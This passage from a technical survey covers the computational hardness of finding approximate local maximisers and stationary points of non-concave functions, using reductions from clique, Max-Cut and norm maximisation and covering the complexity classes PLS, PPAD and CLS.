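If ω ≤ k, then f_k is never positive, so f(x) ≤ −λ‖x‖². If ω ≥ d^(1−τ), let u have the value 1/√ω on a largest clique and 0 elsewhere. Then u has length 1 and f_k(u) = ω/k − 1, which is at least 2λ − 1, so f(u) ≥ λ − 1. For large d, λ − 1 is at least λ/2, so we can take μ = λ/2. The extra term −λ‖x‖² raises L to at most 3d.

The share of L/2 that the reduction uses is now of order d^(−2τ), and τ can be arbitrarily small. Therefore, for every fixed η > 0 and all large enough d, finding an (ε, δ)-local maximiser on the box is NP-hard for ε = Lδ²/d^η. For d = 10⁶ and η = 0.1, d^η is about 4, but the constants in the proof become negligible only when d is far larger than 10⁶.

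### A reduction from Max-Cut

We can remove the dependence on d by using a problem in which the two cases differ by a constant. A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Max-Cut is the problem of finding the largest cut.

It is easy to find a cut containing at least two thirds of the edges of a 3-regular graph, in which every vertex has three neighbours. As *Theoretical Approximation Ratios for Warm-Started QAOA on 3-Regular Max-Cut Instances* (2024) recounts, it is enough to move one vertex at a time until no move improves the cut. Finding a near-optimal cut is hard, by a theorem of Piotr Berman and Marek Karpinski that *Approximation Complexity of Max-Cut on Power Law Graphs* (2016) states for 3-regular graphs with 104n vertices and 156n edges. For these graphs, it is NP-hard to tell whether the largest cut has nearly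 152n edges or more, or only slightly more than 151n or fewer.

Take a 3-regular graph with d vertices, and let M be its Laplacian, the matrix for which yᵀMy is the sum of (yᵢ − yⱼ)² over the edges. The polytope consists of the points (t, y) with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 and |yᵢ| ≤ t/√d for every i, and the function is

f(t, y) = yᵀMy − θt².

(If √d is irrational, we replace the graph by d separate copies of itself, which has d² vertices and the same fraction of edges in its largest cut.)

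For fixed t, the function yᵀMy is convex, so it is largest at a point where every yᵢ is t/√d or −t/√d. The signs define a cut, and each edge in the cut contributes 4t²/d to yᵀMy, while every other edge contributes 0. The graph has 3d/2 edges, so if the largest cut contains a fraction φ of them, the maximum of yᵀMy is 6φt².

The two cases of the theorem give 6φ ≈ 5.846 and 6φ ≈ 5.808. We choose θ ≈ 5.827, halfway between them, and let γ be any constant below half their difference, 1/52. If every cut is small, f ≤ −γt² on the whole polytope. If there is a large cut, f is at least γt² along the ray through the point corresponding to that cut.

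Since ‖y‖ ≤ t, the length of (t, y) is at most √2·t, and it equals √2·t on that ray. The two statements about μ therefore apply with μ = γ/2, and the problem is NP-hard for every ε ≤ γδ²/16. Each (yᵢ − yⱼ)² is at most 2yᵢ² + 2yⱼ², so yᵀMy ≤ 6‖y‖² and L ≤ 12. The ascent bound Lδ²/2 is then at most 6δ², which is about 5,000 times γδ²/16. This factor is the same in every dimension, and the steepness G is also bounded by a constant.

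A wider Max-Cut gap gives a better constant. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm whose cuts contain at least 0.878 times as many edges as the largest cut. When de Klerk surveyed the subject, the best hardness result, by Håstad, ruled out only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated proofs that close the gap between these two ratios. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a direct proof that beating the Goemans–Williamson ratio is NP-hard and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies the same result. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the proof of the conjecture comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean.

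The relevant gap is between graphs whose largest cut contains about 0.8445 of the total edge weight and graphs whose largest cut contains at most about 0.742 of it. *On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026) also uses this gap. These graphs need not be regular, so we scale each coordinate by the square root of the total weight of the edges at its vertex. Then L ≤ 4, the two values of the maximum are 2 × 0.8445t² and 2 × 0.742t², and γ is about 0.10. The factor of 5,000 falls to about 300. No much better gap is possible for Max-Cut, because the Goemans–Williamson algorithm would tell the two kinds of graph apart.

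### The same reduction on the box

The Max-Cut polytope has constraints that link each yᵢ to t, and the box does not. A penalty can take their place. Let t, pᵢ and qᵢ be variables between 0 and 1, and define yᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ and eᵢ = pᵢ + qᵢ − t/√d. For a large constant C, the function is

yᵀMy − θt² − C‖e‖².

If the graph has a large cut, we set t = 1, pᵢ = 1/√d on one side of the cut, qᵢ = 1/√d on the other, and the remaining variables to 0. Then e = 0 and the function's value is at least γ, as before.

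If every cut is small, then |yᵢ| ≤ pᵢ + qᵢ = t/√d + eᵢ, so moving y by a distance of at most ‖e‖ brings it into the range |yᵢ| ≤ t/√d, where yᵀMy ≤ (θ − γ)t². The original yᵀMy exceeds this bound by at most terms of order t‖e‖ and ‖e‖². If C is large enough, the penalty and the margin γt² together outweigh those terms, and the function is at most a negative constant times the squared length of (t, p, q).

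Both μ and L are now constants, so achieving an error of some constant fraction of Lδ² is hard on the box too. The fraction is tiny because the penalty makes L large. By crude estimates, Lδ²/2 is about 20 million times the hard error with the 3-regular gap and about 60,000 times with the Goemans–Williamson gap.

### Meeting the ascent bound

To reach Lδ²/2 itself, we need a problem in which the two cases can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Norm maximisation, which asks for the longest vector in a polytope, has this property. *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2018) studies it for symmetric polytopes, those that contain −y whenever they contain y, and cites a theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a vector within a constant factor of the longest unless P = NP.

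De Klerk describes a randomised algorithm by Yurii Nesterov that achieves at least 2/π (about 0.64) of the maximum of a convex quadratic function on a box. Maximising squared length over a linearly transformed box is a problem of this kind, so the hard polytopes must be more complicated than such boxes.

Let P be a symmetric polytope, and consider the points (t, y) with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 and y in tP, the copy of P scaled by t. Inequalities Cy ≤ b for P become Cy ≤ tb. The function is

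f(t, y) = ‖y‖² − t²,

which has L = 2, so the ascent bound Lδ²/2 is δ². Fix a constant c between 0 and 1, let δ ≤ ½, and suppose that a fast algorithm returns an (ε, δ)-local maximiser x = (t, y) with ε = (1 − c)δ².

Suppose first that ‖x‖ ≥ δ. Moving x towards the origin by δ gains at least −f(x)δ²/‖x‖² if f(x) is negative. This gain is at most (1 − c)δ², so −f(x) ≤ (1 − c)‖x‖². Substituting t² − ‖y‖² for −f(x) and t² + ‖y‖² for ‖x‖² gives

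ct² ≤ (2 − c)‖y‖².

So y/t, which belongs to P, has length at least √(c/2).

Now suppose that ‖x‖ < δ. We show that every vector in P is shorter than 3/c. If not, P contains some y* of length exactly R = 3/c, and also −y*. We choose the sign so that y·y* ≥ 0. Let q = 1/√(1 + R²), which is less than c/3, and move from x by δq(1, y*). This move has length δ. It stays in the polytope because P is convex and t increases to at most 2δ ≤ 1. The move changes f by

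δ²(1 − 2q²) + 2δq(y·y* − t).

Since y·y* ≥ 0 and t < δ, the gain is at least δ²(1 − 2q² − 2q). With q < c/3, this is more than (1 − c)δ², which contradicts the choice of x.

The answer therefore either gives a vector in P of length at least √(c/2) or proves that every vector in P is shorter than 3/c. We run the algorithm on copies of P scaled by successive powers of two until the outcome changes, which takes a number of runs polynomial in the length of the input. We then have a vector whose length is within a factor of 6√2/c^1.5 of the longest, or about 270 for c = 0.1. By the theorem on norm maximisation, this is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

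If P contains very long vectors, f could be very steep, but we can add the constraints |yᵢ| ≤ 3t/c without affecting the argument. G is then at most of order √d/c. So for every fixed c > 0, the problem is NP-hard at ε = (1 − c)Lδ²/2, and gradient ascent solves it in polynomial time at ε = (1 + c)Lδ²/2.

### What stays undecided

The table gives the ratio of Lδ²/2 to the largest error for which each construction proves hardness.

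| Construction | Feasible set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clique, Cai and colleagues | box | 16d³ |
| Clique with a wide gap | box | below d^η for any fixed η > 0 and large d |
| Max-Cut with a penalty | box | about 60,000 |
| Max-Cut | pyramid over a small box | about 300 |
| Norm maximisation | pyramid over a general polytope | any constant above 1 |

For general polytopes, the only open range is a narrow band around Lδ²/2. The proof needs c to stay fixed as d grows, because the approximation factor 6√2/c^1.5 grows as c shrinks, and a factor of √d is easy to achieve. Maximising each coordinate in turn with a linear program finds a vector at least 1/√d times as long as the longest. The argument therefore no longer proves hardness once c is below about 4/d^(1/3).

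When ε = Lδ²/2, every KKT point is a solution, so for quadratic functions NP-hardness at this error would imply NP = co-NP. This does not settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists at this error, and neither does the bound on the number of ascent steps, which grows without limit as ε approaches Lδ²/2.

For the box, a wider range of errors remains open, from about a 60,000th of Lδ²/2 to Lδ²/2 itself. The problem might be tractable at these errors, and Nesterov's algorithm is a reason to doubt that norm maximisation can settle whether it is.

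## Do the constraints cause the hardness?

The functions in the clique, Max-Cut and norm-maximisation reductions are all quadratic, and finding a local maximiser of a quadratic function on the whole space is easy. The gradient is linear in x, so we can find a point where it vanishes by solving linear equations. That point is a local maximiser exactly when the function does not curve upward in any direction, which standard linear algebra can check. The constraints must therefore contribute to the hardness in these reductions. They account for only part of the difficulty, because functions that are not quadratic are hard even without constraints, though at errors of order δ⁴ rather than δ².

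### Curvature away from the boundary

The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The curvature of f along a unit vector u is uᵀ∇²f(x)u. The largest such curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is quick to compute. The Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz if the curvature in any fixed direction changes at a rate of at most ρ as x moves.

Suppose that the gradient at x has length at most a and that the largest eigenvalue is at most b, where b ≥ 0. Then no move of length up to δ gains more than

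aδ + bδ²/2 + ρδ³/6.

Along any straight line from x, the curvature at distance t is at most b + ρt. Integrating once shows that the slope is at most a + bt + ρt²/2, and integrating again gives the bound.

If a is of order ρδ² and b is of order ρδ, the whole bound is of order ρδ³. Yurii Nesterov and Boris Polyak's cubic regularisation method (2006) finds such points for functions on the whole space. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) restates it for minimisation. For maximisation, each step goes from x to the point z that maximises the second-order approximation of f around x minus ρ‖z − x‖³/6. The subtracted term bounds the approximation's error. This subproblem is not concave, but Nesterov and Polyak showed how to solve it in polynomial time.

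A step of length r raises f by at least ρr³/12. At the new point, the gradient has length at most ρr² and the largest eigenvalue is at most 3ρr/2. We can stop after the first step with r ≤ δ, because these bounds imply that no further move of length δ gains more than (1 + 3/4 + 1/6)ρδ³, which is less than 2ρδ³. Each step longer than δ raises f by more than ρδ³/12, so if f can rise by at most B in total, there are fewer than 12B/(ρδ³) such steps. For ρ = L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the possible gain from a move of length δ is below 0.000002, while using the gradient alone gives a bound of only Lδ²/2 = 0.00005.

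### Two curvature tests at the boundary

The eigenvalue test can fail at a corner of the polytope, as we saw with copositive matrices. For example, x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ both have zero gradient at the origin and a Hessian with eigenvalues 1 and −1. On the quadrant where x₁ and x₂ are not negative, the origin is a local maximiser of −x₁x₂, which is never positive there, but not of x₁x₂, which equals t² at (t, t).

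Two tests, which we call the face test and the feasible-direction test, have replaced the eigenvalue condition in the literature. Both apply to exact or approximate KKT points. Papers often label the tests SOSP1 and SOSP2, where SOSP stands for second-order stationary point.

- The face test uses the active constraints, the inequalities that hold with equality at x. It requires curvature at most b in every direction that keeps all of them equalities. These directions form the null space of the active constraints, and they run along the face of the polytope that contains x.
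- The feasible-direction test requires sᵀ∇²f(x)s ≤ b for every feasible move s of length at most 1 that does not lose value to first order, so that ∇f(x)·s ≥ 0.

For a point well inside the polytope, the feasible-direction test is nearly equivalent to the ordinary conditions. Kontogiannis and colleagues show that if a point at distance m ≤ 1 from the boundary passes the feasible-direction test with tolerance a on the gradient and b on the curvature, it satisfies the ordinary conditions with tolerances a/m and b/m².

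The face test takes only linear algebra, but it is vacuous at a corner. At the origin of the quadrant both constraints are active, and only the zero direction keeps them both equalities, so the origin passes the test for x₁x₂. The best move of length δ from there gains δ²/2, which is exactly Lδ²/2, so in this example the face test guarantees no more than the gradient does. *SNAP* (Lu, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example, which for maximisation is x₁² + x₂² on the unit square. The origin passes although it is the worst point in the square. The origin also passes for every clique function f_k and every graph, so finding a point that passes need not give any information about ω.

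Lu and colleagues have such an algorithm. It takes projected gradient steps until they become short, then looks for an upward-curving direction within the current face. Moving along that direction either raises f by a fixed amount or runs into another constraint, which leaves a face of lower dimension. It can run into a new constraint this way at most d times in a row. The number of iterations is polynomial in d and in the inverses of the tolerances, and each iteration takes polynomial time.

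The feasible-direction test rejects the origin for x₁x₂, since the curvature along (1, 1)/√2 is 1, but the test is co-NP-hard to check. For a quadratic function at the origin, it amounts to testing copositivity, and Murty and Kabadi's hardness proof left open the possibility that the test is easy for moderate b. *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn, 2018) ruled this out. It takes f(x) = −½xᵀQx, where Q = kA + kI − J is the matrix from the stable set criterion and k = r − ½. If the graph has no stable set of r vertices, f does not curve upward in any feasible direction. If it has one, the paper shows that the curvature in some feasible direction is at least 1/((2d + 1)√d), or about 0.0005 for 100 vertices. The gap is much wider than this bound. The unit vector with equal entries on the r vertices of the stable set,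 and zeros elsewhere, has curvature r − (r − ½) = ½, so the test is co-NP-hard for every constant b below ½, with L at most d².

### How many constraints does it take?

Even a single constraint can defeat the simplest algorithm. On the whole space, gradient ascent with small steps from a random starting point avoids points with an upward-curving direction, with probability one. Nouiehed and colleagues show that projected gradient ascent has no such guarantee. Their example, with the sign changed, is

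f(x, y) = xy·exp(−x² − y²) − y²/2, subject to x + y ≤ 0.

The method converges to the origin from anywhere in a small square next to (0.5, −0.5), with any constant step size below 2/3. Near the origin on the line x + y = 0, at a point (s, −s) with s > 0, the gradient is about (−s, 2s), which pushes the iterate against the line and towards the origin. The origin passes the face test because f curves downward along the line. But moving from the origin to (−t, −t) increases f by about t²/2, so the origin fails the feasible-direction test.

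With one constraint, this is a limitation of the algorithm, not the problem. We can find the best feasible direction by solving an easier problem for each possible set of constraints active along it. With m constraints there are at most 2^m such sets, so the search takes polynomial time when m is fixed. *A Trust Region Method for Finding Second-Order Stationarity* (2019) builds an algorithm on this observation. The box has 2d constraints, d of which are active at a corner, so the number of sets to check there grows exponentially with the dimension.

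### Removing the constraints raises the degree

The substitution xᵢ = zᵢ² that Ahmadi and Zhang used removes the constraints x ≥ 0 and turns a quadratic into a quartic. Because squaring and taking square roots are both continuous, x is a local maximiser of the quadratic on x ≥ 0 exactly when the vector with entries √xᵢ is a local maximiser of the quartic on the whole space.

The function x₁x₂ becomes z₁²z₂². Its first, second and third derivatives are zero at the origin, so the origin satisfies the interior curvature conditions with a = b = 0. A move of length δ gains at most δ⁴/4, which is consistent with an error of order δ³. A distance of order δ in z corresponds to a distance of order δ² in x, so the gain is still quadratic in the distance in x. The substitution has moved the difficulty from the second derivatives to the fourth. *Variational analysis of determinantal varieties* (Yang,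 Gao and Yuan, 2025) describes a similar shift for matrices of bounded rank, where writing the matrix as a product of factors turns second-order conditions in certain convex-looking problems into fourth-order ones.

Anandkumar and Ge studied what algorithms can achieve using higher derivatives. For maximisation, their p-th order local optimum is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x) + C‖y − x‖^(p+1) for some constant C and all y near x. The origin is a third-order but not a fourth-order local maximiser of −x₁²x₂ − x₂². Moving a short distance from the origin along any straight line does not increase the function, but along the parabola x₂ = −x₁²/2 it equals x₁⁴/4.

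Anandkumar and Ge gave an algorithm whose limit points are all third-order local optima. It alternates cubic regularisation with steps in subspaces where the second derivatives are small and the third derivatives are large. They also proved that finding a fourth-order local optimum is NP-hard, even for functions with bounded derivatives and a global optimum in the unit ball. Their proof starts from a hard polynomial of degree four and adds a term ‖x‖⁶ to keep the optimum near the origin.

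The same idea gives a hardness result with explicit errors for the clique functions. With k = r − ½ and r ≥ 2, define

F(z) = f_k(z₁², …, z_d²) − ‖z‖⁶ on the box [−1,1]^d.

The squares zᵢ² add up to ‖z‖², so the Motzkin–Straus theorem bounds the first term by ‖z‖⁴(1/k − 1/ω), with equality along some ray. We can repeat the proof for f_k, which makes short points jump or double and shrinks long points. For δ ≤ 1/(3d) and ε ≤ δ⁴/(128d²), every (ε, δ)-local maximiser is longer than δ/2 if the graph has a clique of r vertices and shorter than δ/2 if it has none. The term ‖z‖⁶ is too small near the origin to affect this result.

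Far from the origin, ‖z‖⁶ dominates. Since 1/k is at most 2/3, F decreases outward at a rate of at least 0.6 beyond distance 0.8. Every solution is therefore less than 0.9 from the origin and at least 0.1 inside the box. The constraints have no effect in this instance, and the problem is still NP-hard.

The errors are far smaller, though. With d = 100 variables and δ = 0.003, the bound δ⁴/(128d²) is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, compared with about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for the constrained quadratic's bound, δ²/(16d²).

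### Polynomials without constraints

*Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* settles how the difficulty depends on degree for polynomials on the whole space. The table restates the results for maximisation.

| Degree | Is a given point a local maximiser? | Does the gradient vanish anywhere? | Is there a local maximiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
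| 3 | polynomial time | NP-hard | solvable by semidefinite programs |
| 4 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Finding a local maximiser of a cubic is easier than finding a point with zero gradient, even though every local maximiser is such a point. The second derivatives of a cubic change linearly with x, so the points where it does not curve upward in any direction form a convex set, and the cubic is concave there. Algorithms can search this set and ignore critical points outside it.

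The other critical points can encode hard problems. *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* takes quadratic equations q₀(x) = 0, …, q_n(x) = 0 that describe a cut of a required size and forms the cubic Σyᵢqᵢ(x), with a new variable yᵢ for each equation. Its derivative with respect to yᵢ is qᵢ(x), so the gradient can vanish only where x solves the equations. Any solution x also gives a critical point, with every yᵢ equal to 0.

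In 2026 Ahmadi and Hall showed that even rough approximations to critical points are hard to find. Let C be the size of the largest coefficient of a cubic in d variables. At the origin, the gradient has length at most C√d. For any fixed η > 0, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a point where the length is at most C·d^(1/2−η) unless P = NP, even on cubics that have an exact critical point with all coordinates equal to −1, 0 or 1. The proof repeats the quadratic expressions for a clique problem many times, each time with new variables yᵢ. If the required clique doesn't exist, every copy adds at least 1 to the squared length of the gradient at every point.

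A function may also have no approximate critical point short enough to write down. Ahmadi and Hall construct cubics, with all coefficients −1, 0 or 1, whose critical points satisfy x₁ = 1 and xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ² + 1. The coordinates are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and so on, and the number of digits roughly doubles each time. Every point where the gradient is shorter than √d/4 needs exponentially many digits.

These results don't contradict the speed of gradient ascent, because its bound on the number of steps depends on how far f can rise, and a cubic on the whole space can rise forever. Some difficulty remains even when f is bounded above. Ahmadi and Hall prove a similar result for polynomials of degree six that are bounded above, when the algorithm has to stay within distance 2^d of the origin. Box constraints make the problem easier for first-order conditions, because f is bounded on a box and an algorithm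 may stop at a wall where the gradient points outward.

### Are the hard functions too special?

At the origin the clique functions have zero gradient even though every constraint xᵢ ≥ 0 is active, a coincidence that a slight change in f would destroy. Lu and colleagues prove that if we add a linear term q·x with random coefficients to f, then on a box, with probability one, every active constraint has a strictly positive multiplier at every KKT point. (For general polytopes they also randomise the right-hand sides b.) Under this condition, called strict complementarity, the exact face test and the exact feasible-direction test agree, and they conclude that a small random perturbation avoids the intractable test.

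Adding a perturbation of −0.001(x₁ + x₂) to x₁x₂ makes the origin an exact local maximiser, so it passes both tests. But f(t, t) = t² − 0.002t is positive for t > 0.002, and a move of length 0.1 still gains about 0.0049, compared with 0.005 without the perturbation. The tests agree because the perturbation makes the origin the best point in a tiny neighbourhood. Nouiehed and colleagues found the same weakness in the approximate feasible-direction test. In their example, points arbitrarily close to a bad corner pass with any tolerance, because a very small slope rules out the direction that leads uphill.

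The definition of an (ε, δ)-local maximiser is not sensitive to such changes. Suppose that f̃ differs from f by at most η at every feasible point, and that x is an (ε, δ)-local maximiser of f̃. Then for every feasible y within distance δ of x,

f(y) ≤ f̃(y) + η ≤ f̃(x) + ε + η ≤ f(x) + ε + 2η,

so x is an (ε + 2η, δ)-local maximiser of f. An algorithm that handles the perturbed function therefore handles the original one with a slightly larger error, and if that error is still in the hard range, the perturbation has not helped.

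For the clique functions on the polytope x ≥ 0, Σxᵢ ≤ 1, a linear term changes f by at most its largest coefficient. If the algorithm achieves ε = δ²/(32d²) on the perturbed function and the coefficients are at most δ²/(64d²), the total error is at most δ²/(16d²), where the problem is NP-hard. The norm-maximisation construction allows much larger perturbations, up to a constant fraction of Lδ², because it is hard at (1 − c)Lδ²/2 for every fixed c > 0. If the perturbation is random and the algorithm succeeds only with high probability, such an algorithm would give fast randomised algorithms for NP problems, which most complexity theorists also consider very unlikely.

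A larger perturbation can make a difference. On the box, let x be a KKT point that passes the face test with tolerance b, and suppose that the gradient has an outward component of at least σ at each active constraint. Let u + v be a move of length at most δ, with u along the face and v perpendicular to it. The first-order term lowers the objective by at least σ‖v‖. The curvature terms that involve v raise it by at most L‖u‖‖v‖ + L‖v‖²/2 ≤ 3Lδ‖v‖/2. If δ ≤ 2σ/(3L), the first-order loss covers this gain, so the whole move gains at most bδ²/2 + ρδ³/6, the same bound as in the interior.

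The objection is therefore right for neighbourhoods that are small compared with σ/L. But strict complementarity only makes σ positive, and a random linear term with coefficients of size η cannot be expected to make σ larger than about η. Reaching radius δ this way requires η to be at least of order Lδ, while the hardness result covers perturbations only up to order Lδ², which is much smaller when δ is small. Lu and colleagues leave open whether the approximate versions of the two tests agree under strict complementarity.

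## What changes in fixed dimension or at very high precision?

Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1991 that if a search problem always has a solution and a polynomial-time algorithm can check any proposed one, the problem is not NP-hard unless NP = co-NP. Finding KKT points is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard. Cai and colleagues proved that finding an (ε, δ)-local maximiser is NP-hard, although one always exists.

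Megiddo and Papadimitriou argue that if such a problem were NP-hard, a reduction would turn the question of whether a graph has a clique of r vertices into an instance of the problem, and would compute the answer from any solution. Even if the graph has no such clique, the instance has a solution. That solution is a short proof that the clique does not exist, because anyone can check it and then compute the answer "no" from it. Every "no" answer would therefore have a short proof, which would mean NP = co-NP.

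The clique reduction avoids this conclusion because we cannot check its solutions efficiently. With k = r − ½, a returned point far from the origin leads to a clique, but trusting one close to the origin would require confirming that no move of length δ gains more than ε. The argument also shows that, unless NP = co-NP, there are graphs for which no (ε, δ)-local maximiser of f_k has a short proof that it is one.

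### Search problems that always have a solution

TFNP is the class of search problems that meet both of Megiddo and Papadimitriou's conditions. Since these problems are unlikely to be NP-hard, researchers classify them by the argument that guarantees a solution exists.

PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems in which a solution must exist because a search cannot keep improving forever. Its standard problem, LocalOpt, has 2^n states and two short programs, one that gives the value of a state and one that proposes a neighbour. The task is to find a state whose proposed neighbour is no better. Repeatedly moving to a better neighbour must end at such a state, because no state can recur, but it may take almost 2^n moves.

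PPAD contains the problems whose solutions exist because a line must end somewhere. Its standard problem uses a directed graph with 2^n vertices, each with at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. Vertex 1 has an outgoing edge but no incoming edge, and the task is to find another end of a line. The line from vertex 1 cannot revisit a vertex, so it must end, but it too may be exponentially long. PPAD also captures Brouwer's theorem, that every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point.

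Constantinos Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined CLS in 2011 for problems in which both arguments apply. An instance consists of a continuous function p on a cube and a continuous map g from the cube to itself, and the task is to find a point x where moving to g(x) raises p by at most ε. A solution exists because repeated steps cannot keep raising p by more than ε, and also because g has a fixed point. Projected gradient ascent has this form, with p = f and g as the ascent step, so finding approximate KKT points belongs to CLS.

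Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that CLS is smaller than the set of problems in both PPAD and PLS. Fearnley and colleagues disproved this in 2020 by showing that the two are equal. If every problem in CLS had a polynomial-time algorithm, then given one instance of a PPAD-complete problem and one of a PLS-complete problem, we could always solve at least one of them in polynomial time. Several standard cryptographic assumptions, including one about the security of lattice-based encryption, also imply that CLS contains hard problems.

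### Why the number of digits matters

With a fixed number of variables, we can find an (ε, δ)-local maximiser by evaluating the function at every point of a grid with spacing h on the box [0,1]^d. Every point of the box is within distance h√d/2 of a grid point, so the best value on the grid is within Gh√d/2 of the global maximum. Setting h = 2ε/(G√d) makes this error at most ε, so the best grid point is an (ε, δ)-local maximiser for every δ. The grid has about (G√d/(2ε))^d points, which is polynomial in 1/ε for fixed d.

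For d = 2, G = 1 and ε = 0.001, the grid has about 500,000 points. For d = 100 and the same G and ε, it has about 10³⁷⁰. In two variables, the search becomes infeasible only when ε is extremely small. At ε = 10⁻³⁰, the grid has about 5 × 10⁵⁹ points, although ε takes only 30 decimal places to write.

Hardness in fixed dimension therefore concerns algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of ε. Such algorithms are a reasonable goal because they exist for concave functions, where each extra digit takes only modest additional work. The results below show that they probably don't exist for non-concave functions, even in two variables.

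### KKT points in two variables and in many

In the same 2020 paper, Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding an approximate KKT point on the unit square is CLS-complete when the precision may be exponentially small. Their reduction combines a PPAD-complete line problem and a PLS-complete local search problem into a function whose KKT points each give a solution to one or the other.

Fearnley and colleagues divide the square into 2^n × 2^n smaller squares and place the vertices of the line problem along the diagonal. Each edge becomes a path along which f rises if the edge leads to a higher-numbered vertex and falls if it leads to a lower-numbered one. KKT points occur at the ends of lines, as intended, but also wherever a line changes direction, because a rising path meets a falling one there. These extra KKT points do not help locate the end of any line, so they surround each meeting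 point with a labyrinth that encodes the local search problem. Finding the KKT point there then means solving that problem.

*Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020) extended the hardness to explicit polynomials of degree five in many variables, and Fearnley and colleagues extended it to degree two in 2023. The hardness for quadratics requires the number of variables d to grow, because for fixed d one can find even the global maximum by trying every set of up to d active constraints.

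Their quadratic carries out a calculation in steps, with a squared penalty for each step. Suppose we want to maximise 2(x₁ + x₂) by first computing x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and then x₄ = 2x₃. For a small weight w, the function is

w²x₄ − w(x₄ − 2x₃)² − (x₃ − x₁ − x₂)².

If x₃ and x₄ are free to take any value, then at a KKT point x₄ − 2x₃ = w/2 and x₃ − x₁ − x₂ = w², so both steps have small errors. These errors carry the gradient of the output back to the inputs, much as backpropagation does when training a neural network. For example, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) = 2w², which is w² times the derivative of 2(x₁ + x₂).

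A calculation made only of linear steps would be easy to optimise. The nonlinear steps come from the bounds on the variables, because a variable confined to [0,1] cuts off any value outside that range. A calculation with m successive steps needs weights as small as w^m, so the coefficients differ by exponentially large factors. Deligkas and colleagues later removed this requirement with their chains of extra variables, so an algorithm that is fast only when the coefficients are small whole numbers is also unlikely.

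*The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) extended the result from the box to the simplex, showing that finding approximate KKT points of xᵀAx on the simplex is CLS-complete for general symmetric matrices A. The local maximisers of Bomze's function on the simplex are easy to find because its matrix comes from a graph and has only small entries.

Fearnley and colleagues' quadratics contain squared terms, which left open the case of bilinear functions, where no variable appears squared. Giving each variable two copies and replacing x² with the product xy removes the squares, but it can create KKT points where the copies have different values. For example, x − x² on [0,1] has a single KKT point, at ½. The two-copy version, (x + y)/2 − xy, has a KKT point at (½, ½) but also one at (1, 0), from which we learn nothing about the original function.

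Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, got around this by adding control variables, each with its own pair of copies of the original point. If some control lies strictly between 0 and 1 at a KKT point, the KKT conditions force its two copies to agree, and their common value solves the original problem. Otherwise every control is 0 or 1, and together the controls encode a local optimum of a discrete search over a very fine grid, from which one can also recover a solution. Finding KKT points of bilinear functions over a box is therefore CLS-complete when the coefficients may be exponentially large.

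### Without constraints

For first-order conditions, removing the constraints makes the problem harder. *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (2023) shows that finding a point with a short gradient is PLS-complete for bounded, smooth functions on the whole space, even in two variables. In one variable, the number of steps grows only logarithmically in LB/τ, where B bounds the function's size and τ is the permitted gradient length.

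The difference comes from Brouwer's theorem, which needs a closed and bounded domain. The function x/√(1 + x²) is bounded but increases everywhere, so a gradient step on it has no fixed point. Its gradient falls below τ only at a distance of order τ^(−1/3) or more from the origin. The local search argument still guarantees a solution because f is bounded above, so the problem remains in PLS.

Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* that adding a curvature condition does not change the complexity class. Their proof uses a local search that steps along directions of upward curvature as well as the coordinate axes, and rounds every point to a grid. Axis steps alone are not enough because the search can stop too early. For example, f(x, y) = xy − x²y is zero on both axes, so a search limited to axis steps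 would stop at the origin, although f(t, t) = t² − t³ is positive for small nonzero t.

Their paper lists the constrained version as NP-hard, citing earlier work. That entry needs qualification, because the earlier result is about checking whether a given point passes the feasible-direction test. The face test is easy to check, so finding a point that passes it is unlikely to be NP-hard.

### Drawing a search problem as a landscape

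In 2026 Kontogiannis and colleagues determined the complexity of the constrained version. They ask for a KKT point up to tolerance τ on the gradient and √τ on the curvature. Finding such a point is PLS-hard on the unit square under either curvature test, even if G = L = ρ = 1 and every τ-approximate KKT point has both coordinates between 1/12 and 11/12. The two tests agree up to constant factors that far from the boundary, so the hardness cannot come from how either test treats the boundary.

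The reduction starts from a PLS-complete problem called Iter. A short program C maps each of the numbers 1 to 2^n to a number in that range, with C(1) > 1. The task is to find a number v that C maps either to a smaller number or to a larger number that maps to itself. Suppose that C sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to itself and 5 to 1. Then 3 is a solution because it maps to 4, which maps to itself, and 5 is a solution because it maps to a smaller number.

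Kontogiannis and colleagues turn this into a landscape over the square, with f as the height, where an ascent path follows C. Each number v with C(v) ≠ v gets a ridge running north from the southern side, and larger numbers get longer ridges. If C(v) is larger than v and has its own ridge, a second ridge runs east from the northern end of v's ridge to C(v)'s ridge, where the climb continues. In the example, the climb goes from ridge 1 to ridge 2 to ridge 3. It stops at the northern end of ridge 3 because 4 has no ridge, and the surrounding land slopes up to a peak there. Ridge 5 also ends in a peak.

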